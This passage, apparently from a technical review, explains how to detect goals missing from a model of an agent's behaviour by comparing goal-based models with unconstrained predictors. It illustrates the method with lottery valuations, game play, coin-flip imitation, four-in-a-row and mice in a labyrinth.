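The observer can train predictors of different kinds, as Fudenberg and colleagues did when they checked their lookup table against an ensemble of decision trees. Averaging the likelihood ratios of ten predictors keeps the guarantee, and the log of the average is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, below the log-likelihood ratio of the best predictor. The observer can also train on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it. If the gap is still widening at the end, more data would probably widen it further. A more direct check is to simulate an agent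 with a known missing goal, give the predictor a record as long as the real one, and see how often the alarm goes off. If it seldom does, the lack of an alarm on the real record is only weak evidence that no goal is missing.

None of this helps with situations that appear in neither half. If the robot never passed a window, two models that disagree completely about windows get the same score, so the gap contains no information about windows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can bound the error of an inferred reward even when the record doesn't cover every situation, but their measure of error gives little weight to features on which the record has little information. The observer can at least put an upper limit on how common an unseen situation was. If 300 independent forks included no window, windows probably appeared at no more than about 1% of forks, since at any higher rate the chance of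 seeing none would be below 5%. That limit applies only to the environment where the observer collected the record, and another building may have a window at every fork.

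## Can some goal be found to fit any behavior?

An observer who finds a gap may add goals to the candidate set in response. Each addition cannot worsen the best fit to the training data, and if the set becomes wide enough, the gap disappears whatever the agent wants. This is because, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show, any policy with bounded log probabilities is exactly soft-optimal for some reward function.

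### A reward that copies the policy

The reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it, divided by the rationality parameter:

r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s)

Here, s is the situation, which can include the history. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the reward as β log π because their β is the reciprocal of the rationality parameter.

The proof works backward from the agent's last decision. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for an action plus the expected value of the situation it leads to. The value of a situation is

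V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a))

where the sum runs over the available actions. The soft-optimal policy takes each action with probability exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))).

1. Nothing follows the last decision, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a), and exp(β × Q(s, a)) = π(a|s).
2. The agent's probabilities sum to 1, so V(s) = (1/β) × log 1 = 0 in every situation.
3. At the decision before that, the expected value of what follows is therefore 0. Q again equals r, and V is again 0.
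4. The same step works all the way back to the first decision. The soft-optimal policy is then exp(β × r(s, a)) = π(a|s) everywhere, which is the agent's own policy.

Since every situation has the same value, this reward scores only individual actions and gives the robot no reason to reach one situation rather than another. With β = 1, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the robot takes it. At each kind of fork, the window robot gets ln 0.9 = −0.105 for its usual route and ln 0.1 = −2.303 for the other. A robot that chooses at random gets ln 0.5 = −0.693 for either route.

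The bound on log probabilities excludes agents that never take some available action, because the logarithm of zero is negative infinity. A goal with a large enough finite penalty for that action can still approximate such an agent's behavior as closely as the observer likes.

The same formula turns any cloned policy into a reward that makes identical predictions. If any reward counts as a goal, the unconstrained predictor is also a goal-based model, so there can be no gap between the two. A gap can therefore reveal a missing goal only if the observer limits what the candidate goals may refer to.

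An unrestricted reward also hides mistakes in the rule for turning goals into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume people discount future rewards exponentially, although behavioral research suggests they discount hyperbolically. An unrestricted reward can fit an impatient person perfectly by giving a high value to whatever she does on impulse. Skalse and Abate also stress that many reward functions are usually compatible with the same policy, so even a perfect fit does not identify the goal.

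### Goals about outcomes

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial fit by considering only goals about chosen outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts an agent's behavior than chance does.

For a known goal, they consider every average reward that an agent could earn, from the worst possible to the best. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still earning that much, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. When the present state contains everything relevant to the decision, these are the soft-optimal policies, one for each β. The score uses the policy that predicts the agent best:

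MEG = maximum over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k)]

where k is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and the average is over episodes. MEG is therefore a total per episode, while the predictive gap is an average per decision.

For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best β is ln 2 if cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, since 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. Its MEG score is only 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, but a cloned policy would predict no better, so the behavior is noisy and no goal is missing. To look for a missing goal, the observer has to subtract MEG from the unconstrained predictor's advantage over a uniform guess. The difference is the predictive gap multiplied by the number of decisions.

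A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents moving through grids took the optimal action less often as the grids became larger and had more obstacles. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines goal-directedness by comparing an agent's performance with the best its abilities allow, so an agent that measures blocks badly can still get full marks for building the best tower it can. But the observer specifies the task in advance, so this method does not search for other goals.

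To calculate MEG for a known goal, the observer repeats three steps:

1. Work out the soft-optimal policy for the current β, going backward from the last decision.
2. Compare the average reward that this policy earns with what the agent earns.
3. Raise β if the agent earns more, and lower it if the agent earns less.

The slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β is the difference in average reward. Accuracy has no local peaks in β, so the search ends at the best value. Because β is fitted, the units of the reward don't matter. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the value of cheese would change the log probability of the behavior of a mouse that always goes to it from −0.13 to −0.018. Because β can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19.

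If the goal is unknown, the observer chooses the outcome variables and looks for the reward over them that best predicts the agent's behavior. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three distinct goals: to get the cheese, to avoid it, or neither. With many outcomes, a neural network can represent the reward. Training raises the reward for outcomes the agent reaches more often than the model does and lowers it for those the agent reaches less often. Training can stop at a local maximum, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the true score. Both versions require running policies in the agent's environment, so a record of behavior is not enough.

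The score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If the outcomes include the agent's own actions, the observer can again use the reward that copies the policy, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes. If the observer leaves out a variable that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

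If goals can only be about outcomes, some very regular behavior fits no goal. Suppose a robot patrols a square corridor with corners A, B, C and D, always clockwise, and the observer allows any reward that depends only on which corner the robot is at. At A, clockwise leads to B and counterclockwise to D, so a reward predicts the robot's choice only if B has a higher value than D, including future rewards. At C, clockwise leads to D and counterclockwise to B, so D must have the higher value. No reward over corners can do both, and the best one gives each direction a probability of one half. A cloned policy predicts every move, so the gap is 0.693 nats per decision.

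Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the observer has to make too many such choices. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each description gives a different set of outcomes. If there are two mice, each may respond to what it expects the other to do, but the basic model treats everything around the mouse as a randomly varying environment. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. This is a serious objection to measuring how goal-directed a mouse is, but it is less damaging to the search for missing goals, which already tests a particular model. The observer still has to report the outcome variables along with the gap.

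### A known goal that predicts badly

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a grid with 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal square is in the top right. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 in the cliff squares along the top row, and −1 elsewhere. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square farther up than its chosen move would.

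One experiment extended the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated an optimal policy each time. Each policy was scored against the environment's actual reward, and then against the best position-based reward that a small neural network could find.

| Goal squares | MEG, actual reward | MEG, best reward found by the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
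| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

With three goal squares, the network's reward predicts the agent better than the actual reward does, by 16.8 nats per episode, even though the policy is optimal for the actual reward. The policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, but many other policies do equally well under the actual reward, and the soft-optimal model spreads its probability over them. A reward for the nearest squares alone leaves fewer good policies, so the model puts more probability on what the agent does.

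In the other experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time and the optimal action otherwise. With random actions 10% of the time, the actual reward scored 2.4, while the network found a reward that scored 26.1. With random actions half the time, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The agent was pursuing the actual reward in both cases, but its mistakes did not follow the soft-optimal rule, which makes mistakes much rarer when they lose more reward. This agent was as likely to make a random move next to the cliff as anywhere else.

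A smaller example shows how this lowers the score. Suppose an agent errs 5% of the time in each of two equally common decisions, and a mistake loses 1 point in the first and 10 in the second. With the best single β, about 0.42, the model predicts the 1-point mistake 40% of the time and the 10-point mistake 1.5% of the time. A reward that penalizes both mistakes equally would fit perfectly but misrepresent what the agent is trying to achieve. The network may have gained much of its advantage in the same way, by reducing the penalty for the cliff.

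### Comparing three models

The observer can find the source of a gap by scoring three models on the same held-out decisions: the best of the named goals, the best reward of any form over the chosen outcome variables, and the unconstrained predictor. The losses below, in nats per fork, are for ideal versions of these models. The named goal is to take the shorter route.

| Robot | Outcome variables | Named goal | Any reward over the outcomes | Unconstrained predictor |
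|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless robot | Length | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| Window robot | Length, windows passed | 0.573 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Window robot | Length | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.325 |

For the careless robot, as for the mouse, all three models do equally well, so there is no sign of a missing goal.

If a freely chosen reward predicts behavior better than the named goals do, the list may lack a goal that the outcome variables can express. The fitted reward suggests what that goal is. For the window robot, this reward is high for routes with windows. But a large difference can also come from how the agent chooses between equally good options, or from the kinds of mistakes it makes, as CliffWorld shows.

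If the unconstrained predictor does better than every reward over the outcomes, the behavior has a regularity that no goal about those outcomes can explain under the assumed rule. The agent may care about something the observer left out, as in the last row of the table, but it may also have a habit, or the assumed rule may be wrong. The patrolling robot shows that the boundary between a goal and a habit is partly up to the observer. Adding the direction of travel to the outcomes would close its gap, but direction is almost a description of the robot's actions, so the observer has to decide whether going clockwise counts as something the robot wants.

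Closing the gap does not show that the observer has found the agent's final goal. Suppose the window robot passes windows only because sunlight charges its battery, and its route affects the battery in no other way. MacDermott and colleagues prove that some reward over windows must then predict the robot's behavior at least as well as any reward over battery charge does. The observer can therefore explain all the behavior without considering the battery. This also makes the method more practical, because the observer doesn't have to list distant goals if the outcomes include the steps toward them.

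The comparison also depends on finding the best reward. With one goal square in CliffWorld, the actual reward scored 37.8, but the network's reward averaged only 34.3. The search covered rewards over positions, which include the actual reward, so a perfect search would have scored at least 37.8. An observer who compared only the network's reward with an unconstrained predictor would see a gap 3.5 nats per episode larger than with the actual reward, and might attribute the difference to a goal that can't be written as a reward over positions.

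Scoring the named goals as well can reveal when the search for a reward has failed. If the outcome variables cover everything the named goals refer to, a freely chosen reward should fit the training data at least as well as any named goal. If it doesn't, the search has failed, and the observer can restart it from the best named goal. If the free reward is worse only on held-out data, it has probably overfitted. A search can also fail even when its reward fits as well as the named goals, so the observer should run it from several starting points and test it on simulated agents whose rewards are known.

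### How much could the candidate set have fitted?

A small gap is weak evidence for the candidate goals if they could have fitted almost any behavior. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026) measure this flexibility in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* They draw many patterns of behavior at random, find the model's best fit to each, and average the errors. They then divide this average by the average error of a simple baseline to get the model's restrictiveness. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can fit anything, and 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the baseline does. The analyst can also require the random patterns to meet a basic condition, such as valuing a better lottery more than a worse one.

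They applied the measure to two theories of how people value lotteries with two possible prizes. Prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities, was 95% complete on real choices, but its restrictiveness was only 0.28, so it would have fitted most patterns that met the basic requirement. Disappointment aversion, in which people especially dislike results worse than they expected, had a restrictiveness of 0.47 but was only 27% complete. It ruled out more behavior, including much of what people did. Liang notes that prospect theory becomes more restrictive when lotteries have more possible prizes, so a good fit on those lotteries would be better evidence for it.

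The same calculation works for the window robot's candidate goals. A random pattern is a pair of probabilities of taking the shorter route, one for each kind of fork. Suppose the baseline always predicts 0.5, the measure is squared error, and a fifth of the forks have a window. A reward based on length alone, with β of either sign, then has a restrictiveness of 0.32. Because two weights can match any two probabilities, a weighted sum of length and windows has a restrictiveness of 0 and would close the gap for any robot, including the window robot.

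If there were a third kind of fork, with the window on the shorter route, this reward would rule out some behavior. In units where β = 1, the first two kinds of fork imply that a shorter route is worth 2.2 and a window is worth 4.4. A shorter route with a window is therefore worth 6.6 more than the alternative, and the robot should take it 99.9% of the time. If it does so only half the time, the weighted sum is wrong.

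In *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) find more generally that models appear more restrictive over a continuous range of situations than over a finite set of observations. Einsiedler notes that a theory normally comes with a view of which parameter values are plausible. In her comparison of theories of risky choice, the formulas alone excluded little behavior, but limiting the parameters to values supported by earlier research excluded most of what remained. When she drew parameters from those values instead of fitting them, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and disappointment aversion kept 3%. Someone inferring goals from behavior can similarly make a flexible reward more informative by committing to plausible weights before seeing the behavior.

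Restrictiveness and completeness are separate numbers, and they often favor different models. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in one score, the length of the shortest description of the data that a model allows. The score has two parts:

description length = −log(best likelihood for the actual record) + complexity

The complexity is the logarithm of a sum over every record that could have occurred, where each record contributes the highest likelihood that any candidate gives it. A single fixed prediction has a complexity of 0, because its probabilities sum to 1. The more records the candidates can fit well, the higher the complexity.

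Suppose the window robot passes 100 forks, 20 of them with a window, and takes each route exactly as often as its probabilities imply. The scores, in nats, are:

| Candidate set | Loss at best fit | Complexity | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 57.3 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| Weighted sum of length and windows | 32.5 | 4.3 | 36.8 |
| Any reward for any action at each fork | 0 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

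The unrestricted reward fits perfectly, but it could fit any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible records equally well. Its complexity is therefore 100 × ln 2, which equals the loss of a uniform guess, so it explains nothing. Adding windows increases complexity by 1.7 nats and improves the fit by 24.8.

Counting parameters would miss some of these differences. Cueva simulated choices from expected utility and from dual theory, in which people value money in proportion to its amount but distort probabilities. Both theories have two parameters, but for 50 lotteries their complexities were 1.88 and 5.12, respectively. When expected utility had generated the data, two standard criteria that penalize only parameter count picked it 48% of the time. Cross-validation, which scores models on held-out data, picked it 68% of the time, and description length 99%. Cross-validation did poorly because the data were not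 enough to estimate expected utility's parameters precisely, which made its held-out predictions unstable. A more flexible but wrong set of candidate goals could win a held-out comparison for the same reason.

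## How large are the gaps found in people and animals?

Studies of human behavior have found gaps ranging from almost nothing to most of what is predictable. The economists and psychologists who measured them mostly wanted to know how much their models could improve, and weren't looking for missing goals. Where they found a cause, it was usually a distorted sense of probability, a habit, or a flaw in the model of how people plan. Research on mice comes closer to looking for a missing goal, because adding a second goal to the model makes a mouse's route easier to predict.

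### Valuing lotteries

*Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) used 8,906 valuations of lotteries by 179 students in Zurich. The students all saw the same 50 lotteries, half with gains and half with losses, each with two possible prizes. For each one, they gave the smallest certain payment they would prefer to the lottery.

Each of the 50 lotteries has about 179 valuations, enough for a lookup table to serve as the unconstrained predictor. For each lottery, the table predicts the average valuation in the training data. Its errors are large because people disagree about what a lottery is worth, but no other predictor that uses only the prizes and their probabilities could do much better.

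The model under test was cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It predicts that a person will value a lottery at

v⁻¹[w(p) × v(first prize) + (1 − w(p)) × v(second prize)]

where p is the probability of the first prize. The function v turns money into subjective value, with one curve for gains and another for losses. The function w replaces the probability with the weight that people give it, and v⁻¹ turns the result back into money. The naive guess is the lottery's expected value, which is the average of the two prizes weighted by their probabilities.

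| Predictor | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

The error of 68.43 is only 2.85 higher than the table's 65.58. This difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure (4.18 and 3.00), so an unpaired comparison cannot distinguish it from zero. If valuations were normally distributed around each prediction, with the same spread for every lottery, the gap would be ½ × ln(68.43/65.58), or about 0.02 nats per valuation.

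In the 2019 version of the paper, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that prospect theory was 95% complete and expected utility 11%. Like prospect theory, expected utility allows the value of money to rise nonlinearly with the amount, but it uses the stated probabilities without adjusting them. The 11% is doubtful because the formulas in that version left out the last step, which converts value back into money, and the revised paper does not repeat the figure. The revision uses many forms of expected utility as the naive guess, and prospect theory is at least 89% complete against all of them. This is possible only if each form had an error of at least about 91, which would make expected utility at most about a third complete on the table's scale.

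Prospect theory closes most of the large gap left by expected utility, without adding any new outcome for people to care about. In this theory, people weigh probabilities differently and value gains and losses on separate curves. An observer who considered only expected utility might have taken the gap as a sign that people wanted something other than money from a lottery.

A model with high completeness can also miss differences between people. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then predicted each group's answers to the rest. The table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, so some of the apparent noise came from stable differences between students. Prospect theory, fitted to each group separately, was 96% complete. The gap stayed small because the grouping improved both models' predictions.

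The 92% figure also comes from these 50 lotteries. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a network that Peterson and colleagues trained in 2021 on about 13,000 risky-choice problems. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, including ways that the value people give an outcome depends on its context.

### First moves in games

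In another set of experiments, people played two-player games in which each player chose one of three actions. The data contain 23,137 choices from 486 games. Each choice was a first attempt, made without feedback from earlier rounds.

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that players all want a high payoff but reason to different depths. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player picks the action with the highest average payoff against a level-0 opponent, and players at higher levels respond to a mixture of the levels below them. The model has one parameter, which sets how common each level is. Suppose a player's payoffs against the opponent's three possible actions are as follows:

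| Player's action | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 33 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 60 | 63 |

A level-1 player chooses action 3. Both players would get 80, the best joint result, if they both chose action 2, but action 2 has the lowest average payoff.

Fudenberg and colleagues used each model to predict the most likely action in a game and counted how often it was wrong. The lookup table predicted the action most people chose in the training data. The researchers compared three overlapping groups of games.

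| Games | Random guess | Cognitive hierarchy | Lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action is always worse than another | 66% wrong | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| The best joint result requires an action the model does not predict | 66% wrong | 44% | 34% | 68% |
| One action is far better against a random opponent | 66% wrong | 28% | 27% | 97% |

An observer who had only the last group of games would conclude that almost nothing was missing.

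The middle group of games allows a rough check for one possible missing goal, a wish to do well together. In those games, such a wish would lead people to choose differently from the model's prediction. If it caused most of the gap, the model should be less complete there than in the first group, but its completeness is the same in both. The gap in percentage points is only slightly larger, at 10 instead of 8. Fudenberg and colleagues do not settle the cause. Oh and Gobet describe a later network, trained on 90,000 decisions in 2,400 such games, whose results suggest that people reason to different depths in different games. A model with one fixed mixture of reasoning levels cannot represent that, even if it has the right goal.

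### Imitating a coin

Fudenberg and colleagues also asked people online to write strings of eight heads and tails that looked like the flips of a fair coin. The participants had a clear aim, since they would be paid only if an algorithm could not confidently identify their strings as human-made. After the researchers removed people who were plainly not trying, 471 participants and 21,975 strings remained. The models predicted the eighth flip from the first seven.

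People tend to expect a run of heads to be followed by tails, and two economic theories describe this error. One treats a person as drawing heads and tails from an urn without putting them back, so each head makes the next one less likely. In the other, every earlier flip pushes the next one in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on how long ago it came. Always guessing 50% gives a squared error of 0.25. The urn theory lowers this to 0.2494, the other theory to 0.2492, and a lookup table with 128 entries, one for each possible start of a string, to 0.2441. The better theory is therefore only 14% complete, meaning that it achieves 14% of the table's improvement over guessing. The figure falls to 5% if the analysis includes every participant but only their first 25 strings.

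However, this gap is only about 0.010 nats per flip, since a difference in squared error corresponds to about twice as much log probability when probabilities are near one half. Even the table gains only 0.012 nats over guessing, so the model misses most of the small amount that is predictable.

Simple tables capture some of the order that the theories miss. A table based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips achieves 59% of the possible improvement, about four times as much as the better theory. A table based only on the last four flips achieves 36%. People evidently try to balance the whole string, which neither theory captures. This points to a mistaken idea of what chance looks like, since the participants' goal was known and they had a financial reason to pursue it.

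### When a lookup table fails

A lookup table learns each entry separately, so it needs many observations of every situation. The error in each entry adds, on average, the variance of the outcome divided by the number of observations. For the coin strings, the total comes to about

0.244 × 128 / number of training strings

When Fudenberg and colleagues used only a tenth of the strings, each table entry was based on about 15. The formula predicts an extra error of 0.016, and the table's total error was 0.2592, worse than guessing 50% every time. An observer with that little data would have concluded that nothing was predictable and that the theories had no gap.

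With all the data, the extra error is about 0.0016, which is small compared with the table's error of 0.2441 but large compared with its 0.0059 improvement over guessing. Subtracting it puts the lowest achievable error near 0.2425 and lowers the better theory's completeness from 14% to about 11%. For the lotteries, the same correction changes completeness by less than one percentage point, because the table's improvement over the naive guess is much larger. But with a tenth of the lottery data, the table's error was 69.47, higher than the 68.43 that prospect theory reached with the full data.

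More detailed records make the problem worse, since each extra flip doubles the number of entries. A neural network can replace the table, but its score depends on how well it generalizes. Oh and Gobet trained language models of various sizes on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. On new participants in the same experiments, the scores of eight models differed by at most 0.028 nats, as if they were all near a limit. On 18 experiments outside the training data, these eight models differed by up to 0.244 nats, and larger models did better. Oh and Gobet therefore trust such networks to estimate the best possible prediction only for the kinds of experiment in their training data.

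### Planning in four-in-a-row

Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, had enough data to train a network on a board game, with 82.8 million moves from 10.9 million games that 1.2 million people played against a computer on a phone app. Players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

The goal-based model plans ahead in an attempt to win:

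1. It scores a position by counting patterns that could lead to four in a row and adding up their weights.
2. It discards moves that lead to low-scoring positions.
3. It extends the most promising line of play, first for itself and then for its opponent, and updates the scores.
4. It repeats this and then picks the move with the highest score.

The model imitates human error by adding random noise to the scores and sometimes leaving out a pattern. Researchers had tested and refined it in several earlier experiments.

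Like the planning model, the network took only the current board as input, and it gave a probability for every open square. Kuperwajs and colleagues trained 25 versions, with 5 to 80 layers, until larger ones stopped predicting noticeably better. They scored both models on 543,727 games that neither was trained on.

| Predictor | Loss per move in nats | Most likely move was correct |
|---|---|---|
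| Planning model | 2.17 | 34.9% |
| Largest network | 1.87 | 41.7% |

The gap is 0.30 nats per move, so the network gives people's actual moves about 35% more probability than the planning model does. A uniform guess over the open squares would have a loss of roughly 3.3 nats per move, since people make about eight moves in a game. If the uniform guess counts as 0% complete and the network as 100%, the planning model is around 80% complete.

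Looking at the planning model's worst predictions did not reveal much. On 2.7 million moves in the test games, it preferred a different move from the one the person made, but many of these were slips that the network could not predict either. The positions where the two models disagreed most were more informative, and they fell into several kinds:

- **Openings.** People often start in a corner, especially the upper left one, although this has no strategic benefit. The planning model did not expect it.
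- **Immediate threats.** When the opponent was about to win, the planning model often attacked elsewhere. The blocking move created no useful pattern of its own, so it got a low score and the model discarded it before looking ahead. People did not systematically make this mistake.
- **Blocked patterns.** People sometimes extended or defended against a row that no longer had room for four pieces.
- **Play away from the center.** If a game began near an edge, people tended to keep playing close to the existing pieces, while the planning model moved toward the center.

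Kuperwajs and colleagues extended the planning model with a preference for corners, then a weight for immediate threats, then a weight for blocked patterns. The first two together improved its predictions by 0.031 nats per move, mostly because of the threat weight, and the third brought no further improvement. About 90% of the gap remained in the best version. Some of that may reflect differences between players, because the model used one set of weights for all 1.2 million of them, and earlier experiments had found that the weights vary from person to person.

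This gap came from a habit in the players' openings and from faults in how the planning model represented people looking ahead, not from a missing goal. The model already included the goal of winning, which was defined by the rules of the game. An observer who did not know the rules could easily have mistaken the same 0.30 nats for evidence that the players wanted something else.

### Mice in a labyrinth

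With animals, the observer does not know the goals in advance. Much of the work on this problem uses recordings of mice moving freely for seven hours through a dark, branching labyrinth. The labyrinth has 127 nodes where a mouse can turn left, turn right, reverse or stay, and one node has a water port. Ten mice were short of water and another ten were not.

A thirsty mouse in a labyrinth runs to the water and later runs back to the entrance. No fixed reward that depends only on location explains both trips well, because the mouse passes through the same places in opposite directions. Zoe Ashwood and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the reward is a blend of several maps, each giving a value to every location in the labyrinth, and that the blend drifts smoothly over time. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023)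 instead assumes that the animal switches abruptly from one reward function to another, and that the chance of a switch depends only on which reward is active.

Zhu and colleagues first tested both models on a simulated agent whose goals they knew. The agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid toward the far corner. Each time it runs into a barrier, it has a 30% chance of changing its goal, either giving up and heading back to the start or, if it had already given up, resuming the trip. If it is still on the grid at the eighth step, it has a 50% chance of giving up. Because they wrote the agent's policy, they could calculate the ceiling, which is how well the true policy predicts held-out runs.

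Both models predicted better with two goals than with one. As the number of training runs grew, the switching model with two goals nearly reached the ceiling, so hardly any gap remained. The smoothly varying model improved only a little, even when Zhu and colleagues let its blend change quickly.

The results for the real mice were similar. For the thirsty group, the switching model's held-out likelihood rose significantly as the number of goals increased from one to four, while the smoothly varying model gained little. A criterion that penalizes extra parameters favored two goals, one that led straight to the water port and one that led back to the entrance. For the mice with enough water, extra goals did not improve the smoothly varying model.

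Zhu and colleagues conclude that animals probably switch goals in steps. But in the simulated test, their method predicted better than the other model even when each had a single goal and could not switch. They attribute this to a more exact way of solving for the reward. Some of the advantage may come from their model's freedom to give each action at each location its own reward, since the other model's maps give values only to locations. They also ran their model from ten starting points and kept the run that scored best on the test data, which makes its scores somewhat too high.

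Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering method to align the labyrinth routes so that they could be compared, and Zhu and colleagues used the resulting set of about 200 routes per group. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) warns that such curation could introduce bias and distort the natural statistics of the behavior.

### Adding more goals

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps instead. Their model uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps, to judge which goal is active. This lets a switch depend on fatigue or on how much the mouse has drunk. The held-out loss falls with every goal they add:

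| Number of goals | Loss per step in nats | Improvement from the last goal added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.871 | – |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.587 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.546 | 0.041 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.024 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three goals, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. An earlier model called SWIRL, which also takes history into account, had a loss of 0.73 on the same data.

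These improvements may be overstated. The network that infers which goal is active receives the mouse's current action as an input, the same action the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one goal that makes left 90% likely and another that makes right 90% likely. No real predictor can have an average loss below 0.693 nats per turn. But a network that receives the turn as an input can select the matching goal every time, making the loss appear to be only 0.105. Sheng and colleagues discourage rapid switching in the labyrinth, which limits this effect but does not rule it out. The loss with one goal is not affected because there are no other goals to select.

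Even a real improvement in prediction from adding a second goal need not mean that the animal has two goals. In both switching models, the reward for each action at each node can take any value, so a single reward can already reproduce any policy that depends only on the node. A second reward improves the prediction by making it depend on what the mouse did before. A mouse that tended to keep going in the same direction would produce some of the same improvement, with one reward for trips inward and the other for trips outward. The port also gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so even a mouse that wanted only water would have a reason to leave after drinking. The location used to define the rewards includes neither the direction of travel nor the time since the last drink.

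Comparing the two groups of mice gives better evidence that thirst was a real goal. Zhu and colleagues fitted two goals to the mice that had enough water, and neither led to the water port. One kept the mouse wandering in the labyrinth and the other led it to the entrance. A tendency to keep going in one direction would not by itself explain why the route to the water was absent in this group.

In another experiment, the same method found several "intentions" in mice that probably had one goal throughout. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was doing well. Zhu and colleagues fitted three reward functions. Under the first, mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and otherwise switched, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. Under the second, they stayed after a success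 but chose at random after a failure, and were correct 64% of the time. Under the third, they switched after every choice and were correct 56% of the time. All three are ways of looking for water, and they appear as separate rewards because the model's rewards could depend on recent choices and outcomes.

Good prediction is also weak evidence that an account of goal switching is correct. Sheng and colleagues changed the simulated grid so that the agent keeps a hidden count of the barriers it has hit, and each one raises its chance of changing goals at the next by 15 percentage points. Zhu's model has no such memory, yet it predicted the agent's moves almost as well as the recurrent model did. In the labyrinth, there is no known policy to show how well behavior could be predicted, and neither group of researchers trained a goal-free predictor to estimate this. Their results show how much each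 added goal improves prediction, but not how much predictable behavior the goals leave unexplained.

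## Can a gap come from the predictor's flexibility alone?

A neural network can have thousands of adjustable weights, while a goal-based model may have three or four. This flexibility lets the network fit the training data better, even if it is only fitting noise. On held-out data, fitting noise makes predictions worse, so it cannot produce a reliable gap in the network's favor. But a flexible predictor can also learn real regularities that have nothing to do with goals, and these do produce a reliable gap.

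### Overfitting lowers the held-out score

The careless robot chooses the shorter route 74% of the time at every fork. Suppose a predictor estimates a separate probability for each color of floor tile. The robot ignores the tiles, but it might by chance take the shorter route at 41 of 50 forks with green tiles, and the predictor would then estimate 0.82 for green. With n training forks of each color, this predictor scores about 1/(2n) nats per fork better than a model that ignores color on the training data, but about 1/(2n) nats per fork worse on new forks. Both differences are about 0.01 nats per fork when n = 50.

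*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and flexible models of human choices. Its 1,392 participants played games with two slot machines whose average payouts they did not know. In each game, the experimenters dictated four choices, and the participant then made either one or six free ones. A simple logistic model predicted the first free choice from the payouts seen so far, with a bonus for the machine the participant knew less about. The table shows how often this model predicted correctly, and the average for several neural networks.

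| Data and inputs | One free choice: simple model | One free choice: networks | Six free choices: simple model | Six free choices: networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games, participants pooled | 80.7% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| All games, participants distinguished | 79.9% | 81.9% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Each participant's first game only | 88.1% | 82.8% | 76.7% | 75.3% |

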